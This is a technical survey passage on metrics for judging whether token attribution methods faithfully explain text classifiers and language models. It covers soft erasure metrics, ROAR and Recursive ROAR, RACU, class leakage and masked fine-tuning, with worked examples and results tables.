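
Each replacement function compared so far treats a token as either present or absent. A tester must therefore decide how many tokens to erase, and two attributions with the same ranking get the same result, even if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores in one and very different scores in the other. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed zeroing only part of each token's embedding. The token's attribution score determines how much is zeroed, so the tester doesn't need to choose a cut-off.

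### Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency

Soft masking makes a separate random draw for every number in a token's embedding, and either keeps that number or sets it to zero:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector whose entries are each 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Let $a_i$ be the attribution score of token $i$. The tester sets $q_i = a_i$ to measure sufficiency, so important tokens keep most of their entries, and $q_i = 1 - a_i$ to measure comprehensiveness, so important tokens lose most of them.

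Both metrics compare the resulting drop in probability with the drop for a text whose embeddings are all zero. Let $D(x') = \max(0,\, p(x) - p(x'))$, which counts a rise in probability as no drop, and let $D_0$ be the drop for the all-zero text. The definitions then reduce to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(x'_{\text{remove}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(x'_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}$$

where NC and NS stand for normalized comprehensiveness and normalized sufficiency. Higher is better for both, whereas a low value is better for ERASER's sufficiency. Neither is defined if the classifier gives the predicted class at least as much probability on the all-zero text as on the real one, because $D_0$ is then zero.

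In a toy example, the text "superb acting" has two tokens, each with a four-entry embedding. The classifier outputs 0.30 when all entries are zero. Each "superb" entry that is kept adds 0.10, and each "acting" entry that is kept adds 0.05. The full text gets 0.90, so $D_0$ is 0.60. Attribution A gives "superb" a score of 0.75 and "acting" a score of 0.25, and attribution B swaps these scores. A tester who keeps entries according to A keeps an average of three "superb" entries and one "acting" entry.

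| Attribution | Scores | Average output when keeping | Soft-NS | Average output when removing | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

A scores better on both metrics, as it should. The two metrics give the same value because this classifier is linear, and in a linear model both equal the average of the scores weighted by each token's share of $D_0$.

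With soft masking, the sizes of the scores matter, but accurate sizes do not necessarily give the best results. In the toy classifier, "superb" accounts for two-thirds of the drop and "acting" for one-third. An attribution with exactly those scores gets 0.56 on both metrics, while one with the exaggerated scores 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.66.

The formula also needs scores between 0 and 1. Gradient-times-input and IG scores can be negative or larger than 1, so the tester has to rescale them first. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores changes the result of soft erasure, though not of hard erasure.

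### Results against the hard metrics

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft metrics with normalized versions of ERASER's metrics, averaged over the usual five erasure levels. They measured diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a real attribution above random scores. The five attributions were attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient-times-input, IG, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. IG and DeepLIFT both used an all-zero reference, matching the all-zero text in the metric. The classifiers were BERT for film reviews (SST) and news topics (AG News), SciBERT for abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference), and RoBERTa for reading comprehension (MultiRC), each trained with five random seeds.

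| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: hard → soft | Sufficiency: hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 40.9% → 43.1% | 38.4% → 46.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 31.5% → 62.8% | 34.4% → 56.0% |
| AG News | 41.6% → 64.9% | 38.5% → 29.4% |
| MultiRC | 43.4% → 40.6% | 28.2% → 52.7% |
| Average | 39.4% → 52.9% | 34.9% → 46.2% |

The soft metrics did better than the hard metrics on average and in six of the eight comparisons. But soft comprehensiveness is barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and soft sufficiency is below it. The hard metrics are much worse than chance here, although Chan and colleagues had found them well above chance on BERT. Ties, which count as failures, may explain part of the gap. The normalized metrics set every negative drop to zero, so a real and a random attribution can both score exactly 0. Chan's pool of attributions also included LIME and one-at-a-time erasure, which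 tend to do well on erasure tests.

On SST, soft comprehensiveness had a higher average diagnosticity than its hard version mainly because of DeepLIFT, whose diagnosticity rose from 41.3 to 56.2 per cent, while that of IG fell from 53.5 to 39.5. On AG News, all five attributions had nearly the same diagnosticity, between 64.0 and 65.8 per cent for soft comprehensiveness and between 28.3 and 30.2 for soft sufficiency. The soft metrics probably respond to something that the five methods' scores share and random scores lack, such as how they are distributed between 0 and 1. Methods that rank tokens differently would be unlikely to produce such similar results if the metrics responded mostly to the rankings.

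Soft erasure removes the need to choose how many tokens to erase or keep. When Zhao and Aletras computed the hard metrics at single lengths on SST and AG News, diagnosticity first rose and then fell as they erased or kept more tokens. They attribute the fall to random selections, which contain enough useful words once they are long enough. No single length was best for all four datasets.

### Whether partly zeroed embeddings are more familiar

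Zhao and Aletras argue that soft masking is also more robust to distribution shift, because it avoids masking whole tokens. They did not measure how familiar the masked inputs are to the model. Higher diagnosticity is indirect evidence at best, since it could have other causes.

A partly zeroed embedding is not a normal input, because no word in the vocabulary has one. It does resemble the result of dropout, a training technique that sets random entries to zero so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Zhao and Aletras describe their method as a special case of dropout. BERT was trained with a dropout rate of 10 per cent, so losing a tenth of an embedding's entries may be fairly harmless. But if an attribution's scores average 0.1, only the comprehensiveness test stays near that rate, while the sufficiency test zeroes 90 per cent of all entries. Dropout also enlarges the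 surviving entries during training to compensate for the missing ones, which soft masking does not do.

A second difficulty is that a partly zeroed token may still be recognizable. If a random half of the embedding's entries are zeroed, its cosine similarity to the original is about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. With only a quarter of the entries left, it is still about 0.5. The model may therefore treat a half-erased "superb" almost like the whole word, so the share of entries erased does not reliably indicate how much information is lost.

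The experiments by Hase and colleagues on replacement functions give another reason to doubt the claim about distribution shift. The zero vector did worse than the mask token in those experiments, and soft masking approaches the zero vector as more entries are set to zero. A similar comparison of accuracy could show whether partial zeroing is any better. Until that is tested, the claim is plausible for light masking and doubtful for heavy masking.

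Zhao and Aletras also tried two other soft perturbations, one that added random noise to the embeddings and one that replaced the attention mask's zeros and ones with values based on the attribution scores. In early experiments, both did worse than zeroing entries, possibly because of how they were tuned. The attention version would have been the more natural test of familiarity, given how well the ordinary attention mask worked for Hase.

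### Soft metrics for generated text

At each step, a generative language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary rather than to a fixed set of classes, and each generated token needs its own attribution over the preceding text. Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted the soft metrics to this setting in *ReAGent*. They first treated the next token as the predicted class, but its probability was too sensitive to perturbation, often falling almost to zero whichever tokens the attribution had marked.

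They therefore compare the whole distribution before and after masking. If $P$ and $P'$ are the two distributions over a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, their Hellinger distance is

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{v} \left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible token in common. For a vocabulary of two tokens whose probabilities change from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.36 and 0.64, the square roots change by 0.2 each, and the distance is 0.2. In the generative metrics this distance replaces the drop in probability:

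$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}$$

All three distances start from the model's distribution for the intact text, and $H_0$ is the distance to its distribution for an all-zero input.

Unlike a drop in probability, the Hellinger distance has no sign, so a token that lowered the predicted word's probability counts as much as one that raised it. Soft-NC also has no upper limit, and it exceeds 1 whenever partial masking changes the output more than zeroing the entire prompt does.

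ReAGent itself is an attribution method that needs no gradients. It starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30 per cent of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
2. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the generated token.
3. Add $\ln\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$ to the running scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the others. A drop of 0.6 changes them by 1.39.
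4. Replace the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores, and stop if the generated token is still among the model's top three candidates.

Zhao and Shan tested it on sentences designed to elicit a related word (such as a country's capital), questions about short stories, and the openings of biographies. The table shows Soft-NC averaged over these three kinds of prompt, as the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the random score, so a value above 0 is better than random.

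| Model | Gradient-times-input | IG | ReAGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354M | 1.94 | 2.41 | 3.20 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 2.64 | 3.44 | 5.47 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 1.86 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| OPT, 350M | 0.24 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| OPT, 1.3B | −0.12 | 0.33 | 3.75 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 5.25 |

Both gradient methods did much better than random on the GPT models but only slightly better, if at all, on the OPT models. On Soft-NS, gradient-times-input was worse than random on five of the six models. IG's average Soft-NS across the models was better than random on all three kinds of prompt, but only slightly on the story questions (0.045). ReAGent had the best averages in nearly every comparison. Some of its lead, like LIME's on ERASER, may come from the method's resemblance to the test. A flaw in the metrics makes the rest harder to interpret.

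### Higher scores keep more text

An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 contains no information about which tokens matter, yet it gets a perfect result on both soft metrics for any model. When the tester uses these scores to keep embedding entries, the whole text remains and the output does not change. When the tester uses them to remove entries, the output is that of the all-zero text.

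The same problem can reverse a comparison between ordinary attributions. In the "superb acting" example, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 rank the words in the wrong order but get 0.70 on both metrics, compared with 0.58 for attribution A. One of Zhao and Aletras's own examples fits this pattern. IG gave the tokens of an AG News item very similar scores, yet its Soft-NC was 0.997 and its Soft-NS 0.962, against 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. They count this as a success for the soft metrics, because the hard ones barely distinguished IG from random scores. But a list of uniformly high scores would also get values close to 1 on both soft metrics.

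*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified this bias. The expected share of text that survives in the sufficiency test is the mean of the attribution scores, so two methods with different means are tested on different amounts of text. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the raw scores of saliency (the paper's name for the plain gradient), gradient-times-input and IG kept 21, 19 and 18 words on average, while random scores kept 80. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, well above the 0.086 to 0.089 of the three gradient methods, but they had no such advantage on Soft-NC, where all four were between 0.005 and 0.006. The paper's claim that larger means will "inevitably" yield better results is therefore too strong for real models, although comparing methods with different means is still unfair.

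Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the mean equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ are the scores of the $m$ tokens. For scores between 0 and 1, a larger $\alpha$ lowers the mean and a smaller one raises it, and the order stays the same. A numerical search finds the right value. The corrected metrics are called π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

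The next table applies the correction to two lists with the same order. It assumes a linear model in which the three tokens account for one-half, one-third and one-sixth of the total drop, so both soft metrics have the same expected value.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Expected share kept | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Metric with raw scores | 0.70 | 0.33 |
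| $\alpha$ for $\pi = 0.5$ | 1.47 | 0.485 |
| Corrected scores | 0.86, 0.47, 0.17 | 0.71, 0.46, 0.33 |
| Metric with corrected scores | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The gap shrinks from 0.37 to 0.05. The rest remains because A's scores still separate the tokens more sharply than B's. Huang and Chan say that methods that do well on their metrics produce "well-calibrated probabilities of importance". The earlier example contradicts this, because the exaggerated scores of 0.99 and 0.01 beat the accurate scores of two-thirds and one-third even though both pairs have the same mean. The correction also cannot reach every target. A score of exactly 0 stays at 0 for any positive $\alpha$, so if half the scores are 0, the correction can never keep more than half the text.

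### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan computed the corrected metrics for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under each curve. Their formula draws one random value per token rather than one per embedding entry, so in a given sample each token's embedding is either kept intact or set entirely to zero. The results therefore concern randomized erasure with zero vectors and leave open whether partial zeroing helps.

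The tests were run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in two ways. With dynamic attention, the model recomputes its attention weights for the masked text, as it normally would. With fixed attention, it reuses the weights from the intact text, so masking a token removes its content but cannot redirect attention to other tokens. Each cell gives π-Soft-NS followed by π-Soft-NC, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better for both.

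| Model and attention | Saliency | Gradient-times-input | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dynamic | 0.339 / 0.756 | 0.329 / 0.974 | 0.331 / 0.872 | 0.379 / 1.078 |
| Mistral, dynamic | 0.348 / 0.405 | 0.334 / 0.401 | 0.310 / 0.373 | 0.333 / 0.548 |
| Llama, fixed | 0.575 / 0.516 | 0.582 / 0.523 | 0.571 / 0.511 | 0.482 / 0.466 |
| Mistral, fixed | 0.553 / 0.644 | 0.551 / 0.611 | 0.541 / 0.601 | 0.476 / 0.602 |

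With dynamic attention, random scores beat all three gradient methods on both metrics for Llama and on π-Soft-NC for Mistral, even though the amount of text was equalized. The Llama result on π-Soft-NC depends on BoolQ, where random scores reached 2.381, meaning that partial masking disturbed the output more than twice as much as an all-zero prompt. Without BoolQ, gradient-times-input would lead random scores by 0.776 to 0.753. The Mistral result is more robust because random scores beat all three methods on every dataset.

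Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design spreads importance over many tokens, so masking scattered across the input harms the model's performance more. This does not explain why random scores also did so well on Llama, which shares only grouped-query attention of the two design features they name.

When attention weights are fixed at their values for the intact text, all three gradient methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS for both models and on π-Soft-NC for Llama. On π-Soft-NC for Mistral, they nearly tied with random scores because of one dataset, SST-2, and won on the other four. This suggests that random scores did well under dynamic attention because of how zeroed tokens disrupt the model's attention, which had little to do with which words carried the evidence. However, the fixed weights still reflect the erased tokens, so the test no longer removes those tokens completely.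 It also measures a computation that the deployed model never performs.

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which use only the order of the scores, agree better with the fixed-attention results. On three classification datasets, Huang and Chan removed or added 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original. On average, all three gradient methods beat random order in both tests on both models. For insertion on Llama, where lower is better, they scored 0.144 to 0.153, compared with 0.213 for random order. The deletion margins were smaller (0.245 to 0.265, compared with 0.231 for random order; higher is better), and on IMDb, saliency and IG did slightly worse than random. ReAGent was close to random in these tests (0.237 for deletion and 0.212 for insertion), as it was under fixed attention. Its large lead in Zhao and Shan's experiments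 may therefore be partly due to the uncorrected metrics, although the models and most of the tasks were different.

Huang and Chan also evaluate their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with softened attention weights and spreads its scores over many tokens. With dynamic attention, it had the best average in three of the four comparisons and lost only to random scores in the fourth, Mistral's π-Soft-NC. With fixed attention, gradient-times-input beat it in three of four. According to an appendix, they chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, based on the same metrics, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. They also argue there that the metrics do not simply reward evenly spread scores, because random scores are evenly spread and perform poorly. Random scores do perform poorly with fixed attention, but with dynamic attention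 they came first or second on three of the four averages.

The results on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were more favourable to gradients. Saliency, gradient-times-input and IG had π-Soft-NS averages between 0.595 and 0.603, compared with 0.510 for random scores. On π-Soft-NC, only saliency beat random scores, with 0.385 against 0.377. Soft masking thus separates gradients from random scores on some models but not others, and the outcome depends more on whether the model is allowed to redirect its attention than on which of the three gradient methods is used.

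## Retraining and fine-tuning on text with tokens removed

Soft masking changes how the tester erases tokens and leaves the classifier unchanged. The alternative is to train the classifier on text with missing tokens, as Counterfactual Training does. ROAR trains a new classifier for every set of erased texts, while the later method of masked fine-tuning produces a single classifier for all of them.

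### ROAR as an algorithm

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for images. Applied to text, it has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Use it to compute attribution scores for every text in the training set and the test set.
3. In each text, replace the top-scoring share of tokens, such as 10 per cent, with an uninformative value.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
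5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for larger shares, with several training runs for each.
6. Do the same with tokens chosen at random.

An attribution method passes ROAR if classifiers retrained without the tokens it ranks highest are less accurate than classifiers retrained without randomly chosen tokens. ROAR produces an accuracy curve for a whole dataset, so it cannot evaluate the attribution of a single text.

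Step 4 is needed because a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. If accuracy then falls further than with random erasure, Hooker and her co-authors consider it very likely that the original model used the removed inputs. If accuracy does not fall further, either the inputs did not matter or other inputs hold the same information.

On three image datasets, gradients and IG did no better than random erasure, and usually did worse. But these rankings put pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which moved those pixels to the top, both methods did slightly better than random. The image results therefore give little reason to distrust the gradient score for text, because that score has no sign.

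Retraining takes a lot of computation. The image study covered 18 attribution methods and needed five training runs on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 runs in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five erasure levels with three runs each. Even those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used a dataset of much smaller images.

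### Redundant words and Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They replace tokens with the mask token instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length. They use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." to show how redundant words can hide an attribution's faithfulness. The review has ten tokens, counting the full stops, so each 10 per cent step masks one. In the table, a blank stands for the mask token.

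| Share masked | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The movie is great . I really liked it . | The movie is great . I really liked it . |
| 10% | The movie is ___ . I really liked it . | The movie is ___ . I really liked it . |
| 20% | The ___ is ___ . I really liked it . | The movie is ___ . I really ___ it . |

Suppose the original classifier relies on "great" and hardly uses "liked". A faithful attribution ranks "great" first and may rank "liked" below "movie". ROAR computes the scores only once, so masking 20 per cent of the tokens removes "great" and "movie". The retrained classifier learns to use "liked", so accuracy stays high even though the attribution was right about the original classifier.

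Recursive ROAR recomputes the attribution scores after every round. Once the tester has masked "great" and retrained, the new classifier has to rely on "liked". A faithful attribution of the new classifier ranks "liked" first, and the tester masks it in the next round. Tokens masked in earlier rounds stay masked.

Under ROAR, an attribution that does no better than random may still be faithful, because redundancy could explain the result. Madsen and colleagues treat the same outcome under Recursive ROAR as a sign that the attribution is not faithful. In their experiments, the choice between the two tests mattered most for Diabetes, a set of hospital records that average over 2,200 tokens and contain much repetition. Masking by gradient scores beat random masking there only when the scores were recomputed.

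The repair is complete only if each round masks a single token, which would take too many training runs for long texts. Madsen et al. instead masked 10 per cent of tokens per round, and checked the effect of step size by also masking up to ten tokens one at a time. On bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions, masking about 30 tokens at once in gradient order left RoBERTa's accuracy at 65 per cent. Masking only ten, with retraining after each, lowered it to 30 per cent. Large steps can therefore make an attribution look much less faithful than small ones would.

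They also tested the recursion on the 16-feature data with which Hooker had argued for retraining. Each example has a hidden signal $z$, and its features and label are

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is the noise that all 16 features share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each. The four informative features, for which $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero, are redundant because they all reflect the same $z$.

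Hooker had used removal orders fixed in advance. Madsen and colleagues instead used the weights of a fitted linear model as the attribution. With these scores, ROAR gave a worse curve than the ideal order, which removes the four informative features first, while Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order exactly. They conclude that the metric is optimal, but one small linear problem is weak evidence for that. The ideal order also reflects which features carry information about the label, and these may not be the features a fitted model uses.

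### RACU

The same paper condenses each curve into one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_1, \dots, r_I$ be the masked shares from 0 to 100 per cent, $p_i$ the performance after masking a share $r_i$ in the attribution's order, and $b_i$ the performance after masking the same share at random. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1} - r_i)\big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1} - r_i)\big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\big]}$$

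The numerator is the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve. The denominator is the area between the random curve and a flat line at $b_I$, the performance with everything masked. A value of zero means the attribution is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse.

For example, suppose accuracy is 90, 80 and 50 per cent when 0, 50 and 100 per cent of tokens are masked at random, and 90, 60 and 50 per cent when they are masked by attribution. The attribution's advantage is 0, 20 and 0 points, which gives an area of $5 + 5 = 10$. The random curve is 40, 30 and 0 points above the flat line, which gives an area of $17.5 + 7.5 = 25$. RACU is $10/25$, or 40 per cent.

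With three masking levels, even an attribution that reached 50 per cent accuracy at the second level would score only 60 per cent, because both curves start at the same point. Masking in steps of 10 per cent brings this maximum closer to 100 per cent. The score becomes unstable if masking every token hardly lowers performance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Recursive ROAR on eight datasets

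Madsen and colleagues used two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB), two sets of hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes), the sentence pairs of SNLI, and three bAbI tasks, whose questions require one, two or three sentences of a story to answer. They trained two classifiers with five random seeds each, RoBERTa-base and a BiLSTM with an attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

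Their gradient score differs slightly from the one defined earlier. They differentiate the logit with respect to the word's one-hot vector instead of its embedding, which gives one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and take the length of the result. This can rank tokens differently from the length of the embedding gradient. Gradient-times-input is the entry for the word that appears in the input. IG averages 50 gradients and uses a zero baseline. A later paper from the same group lists these results for gradient-times-input and IG as absolute values.

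The table gives RACU in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals for RoBERTa. The last column gives the BiLSTM's scores for gradient, gradient-times-input and IG, in that order.

| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) | 18.7, −10.7, −13.9 |
| IMDB | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 16.9 (13.9 to 18.0) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) | 3.1, 28.4, 32.5 |
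| SST | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) | 7.6, 28.0, 37.8 |
| Anemia | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) | 1.0, 0.8, 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) | 57.4, 33.7, 11.4 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 (61.6 to 66.8) | 52.1 (48.4 to 53.9) | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) | 66.1, 71.2, 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) | 66.3, 66.7, 34.6 |
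| bAbI-3 | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) | 73.0, 53.9, 25.9 |

With RoBERTa, IG was clearly best on SNLI and both sets of film reviews, and the gradient was clearly better than IG on all three bAbI tasks. The intervals for the hospital records are too wide to rank the methods. Gradient-times-input scored lower than the gradient on every dataset, although the intervals overlap on three of them.

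The BiLSTM results differ greatly from the RoBERTa results. On SNLI, IG scores 56.7 with RoBERTa but does worse than random masking with the BiLSTM. On IMDB, the gradient scores 25.4 with RoBERTa but almost zero with the BiLSTM, while gradient-times-input does well with the BiLSTM. Madsen et al. conclude that faithfulness depends on the task and the model, so they cannot recommend any one method in general. They advise practitioners to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

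They also found that accuracy usually fell most steeply as the first 10 or 20 per cent of tokens were removed. Their explanation is that the methods rank the most important tokens well and the rest poorly.

The same RACU score can represent different losses of accuracy on different datasets. On SNLI, the tester masks only one sentence of each pair, and RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 91 per cent without masking to 71 per cent with that sentence completely masked. A RACU of 50 therefore represents half the available area within a 20-point range. On IMDB, the range is 62 points, from 95 to 33 per cent.

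Testing an attribution method at removal levels from 10 to 90 per cent, in steps of 10 and with five seeds, requires 45 classifiers per dataset and architecture. These can be trained in parallel for ROAR, but in Recursive ROAR each round must finish before the next scores can be computed. IG accounted for about two-thirds of the total computing time. Madsen and colleagues rarely found the extra computing time worthwhile, and they note that the retraining approach is hard to apply to models that are difficult to fine-tune repeatedly.

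### Class leakage

Masking can also reveal the label. In a set of 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, "bad" might appear in 50 of the negative ones and, in phrases such as "not bad", in 10 of the positive ones. An attribution for the correct label ranks "bad" highest in the negative reviews that contain it, because it is evidence for that label, but ranks other words highest in the positive reviews. After the first round of masking, "bad" remains only in the 10 positive reviews, so a retrained classifier can learn that "bad" means positive and be right about every review that still contains it.

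Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage. It can raise accuracy as the tester masks more text, which should be impossible if masking only removed information. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at 60 per cent masking. Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for the correct label because removing the evidence for a wrong prediction would improve accuracy. Using the predicted label instead would probably not reduce leakage much, because an accurate classifier predicts the correct label for nearly every text in its own training data.

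Recursively recomputing attributions after each retraining can remove some of this label leakage. Once "bad" has become evidence for the positive class, a faithful attribution of the new classifier ranks it high in positive reviews, so the next round masks it there too. But masking other words in the meantime may leak the label again.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained image classifier can use the locations of missing pixels as a clue to the label. In text, the positions of mask tokens could also leak the label, as the position of a selected word can in cooperative rationalization.

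Madsen and his co-authors argue that class leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more. This seems right when an attribution is compared with random masking, which does not depend on the label. The argument is less safe when two attributions are compared, since one that picks out words typical of a class may leak more than a less specific one. This makes IG's score of −27.9 on bAbI-3 suspect. RoBERTa's training on that task was also unstable, with an unmasked accuracy of 81 per cent and an interval from 61 to 88.

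### Testing a different model

Hase and his co-authors objected to ROAR because a retrained classifier is a different model, and this objection also applies to Recursive ROAR. If the original classifier relied on "great" and the retrained one relies on "liked", the retrained classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of how important "great" was to the original. Because Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores, the attribution method has to explain each classifier in the sequence, but the final number still describes the sequence as a whole. Madsen and colleagues accept this, saying that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model, and that the intervals show what to expect of a single model.

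Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that changing an attribution can improve its ROAR result while removing all its information about the model. In their example, an input has two features, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first. The original attribution marks whichever feature a given model relies on. Its replacement marks the first feature for every model, so it carries no information about any of them. The replacement still gets the best possible result, because removing the first feature destroys all information about the label.

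The same could happen with text. A sentiment dictionary that gives "superb" a high score for every classifier would mark many words whose removal makes reviews harder to classify, so it might do well on ROAR even for a classifier that does not use those words. A good result therefore shows that the marked tokens are informative about the label, but concluding that the classifier used them requires a further argument.

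In experiments on images, Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps without using any information from the model. A Gaussian filter lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. Most of the effect seems to come from the shape of the erased region. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left accuracy at 71.0 per cent, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it at 28.2 per cent.

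A random ordering is not a neutral comparison for images, because scattered gaps are easy to fill from neighbouring pixels. For text, the corresponding question is whether erasing a run of neighbouring words does more damage than erasing scattered ones. Song and his co-authors leave text to future work.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by preparing the classifier for masks before the test. They start from RoBERTa, whose pretraining masks only about 15 per cent of the tokens, while an erasure test masks anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning may also undo the model's training on the mask token.

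Their method, masked fine-tuning, divides each training batch in half. One half stays intact to preserve performance on ordinary text. For each text in the other half, the method draws a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent, masks that share of the tokens at random and keeps the label. The validation set, which determines when to stop training, contains an intact and a masked copy of each text. Counterfactual Training uses the same basic approach but draws the masking rate from four fixed values. A continuous range suits a test that masks the text step by step until every token is masked.

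The team tested RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million) on 16 datasets, with five seeds each. Averaged over the datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact text. When every training text had masks, accuracy fell and some runs failed to learn the task. Even with masked fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large failed in up to three of five runs on the harder bAbI tasks, and the averages exclude such runs. Masked fine-tuning needed roughly twice as many epochs (passes through the data).

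A simple check uses completely masked text. A classifier can then do no better than predict the most common class, unless the length of the text or an unmasked second sentence gives a clue. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that on average, which shows that they react arbitrarily to a text full of mask tokens. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

### The MaSF test

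Between the two extremes, nobody knows in advance how accurate a classifier should be on partly masked text. Madsen and colleagues therefore test whether the classifier's internal activations look normal when it reads the test's masked texts. They use MaSF, a statistical test from computer vision that combines three operations (maximum, Simes and Fisher):

1. Run the classifier on randomly masked validation texts. For each dimension of each layer, record the largest activation at any position in the text.
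2. Mask a test text according to an attribution and record the same values. For each value, find the share of validation values below it and the share above it. The smaller share is the p-value, so a very low or very high activation gets a small one.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. Sort the $N$ values, multiply the $i$-th smallest by $N/i$, and keep the smallest product.
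4. Compare each layer's result with the corresponding results for the validation texts, which gives one p-value per layer.
5. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln p$, and compare the sum with the validation texts again to get one p-value for the text.
6. Combine the p-values of all test texts by Simes's method. A result below 0.05 counts as out-of-distribution.

Simes's method guards against false alarms from making many comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of p-values divided by its rank, and takes the smallest product. With p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the products are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the combined p-value is 0.03 rather than 0.01.

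The masked texts consistently passed this test for all the attributions after masked fine-tuning, but often failed it after ordinary fine-tuning. BoolQ was an exception under ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because its training set is too small to make RoBERTa forget the mask token. A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at 100 per cent masking even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and his co-authors blame the test, since the random masking rates produce very few completely masked validation texts.

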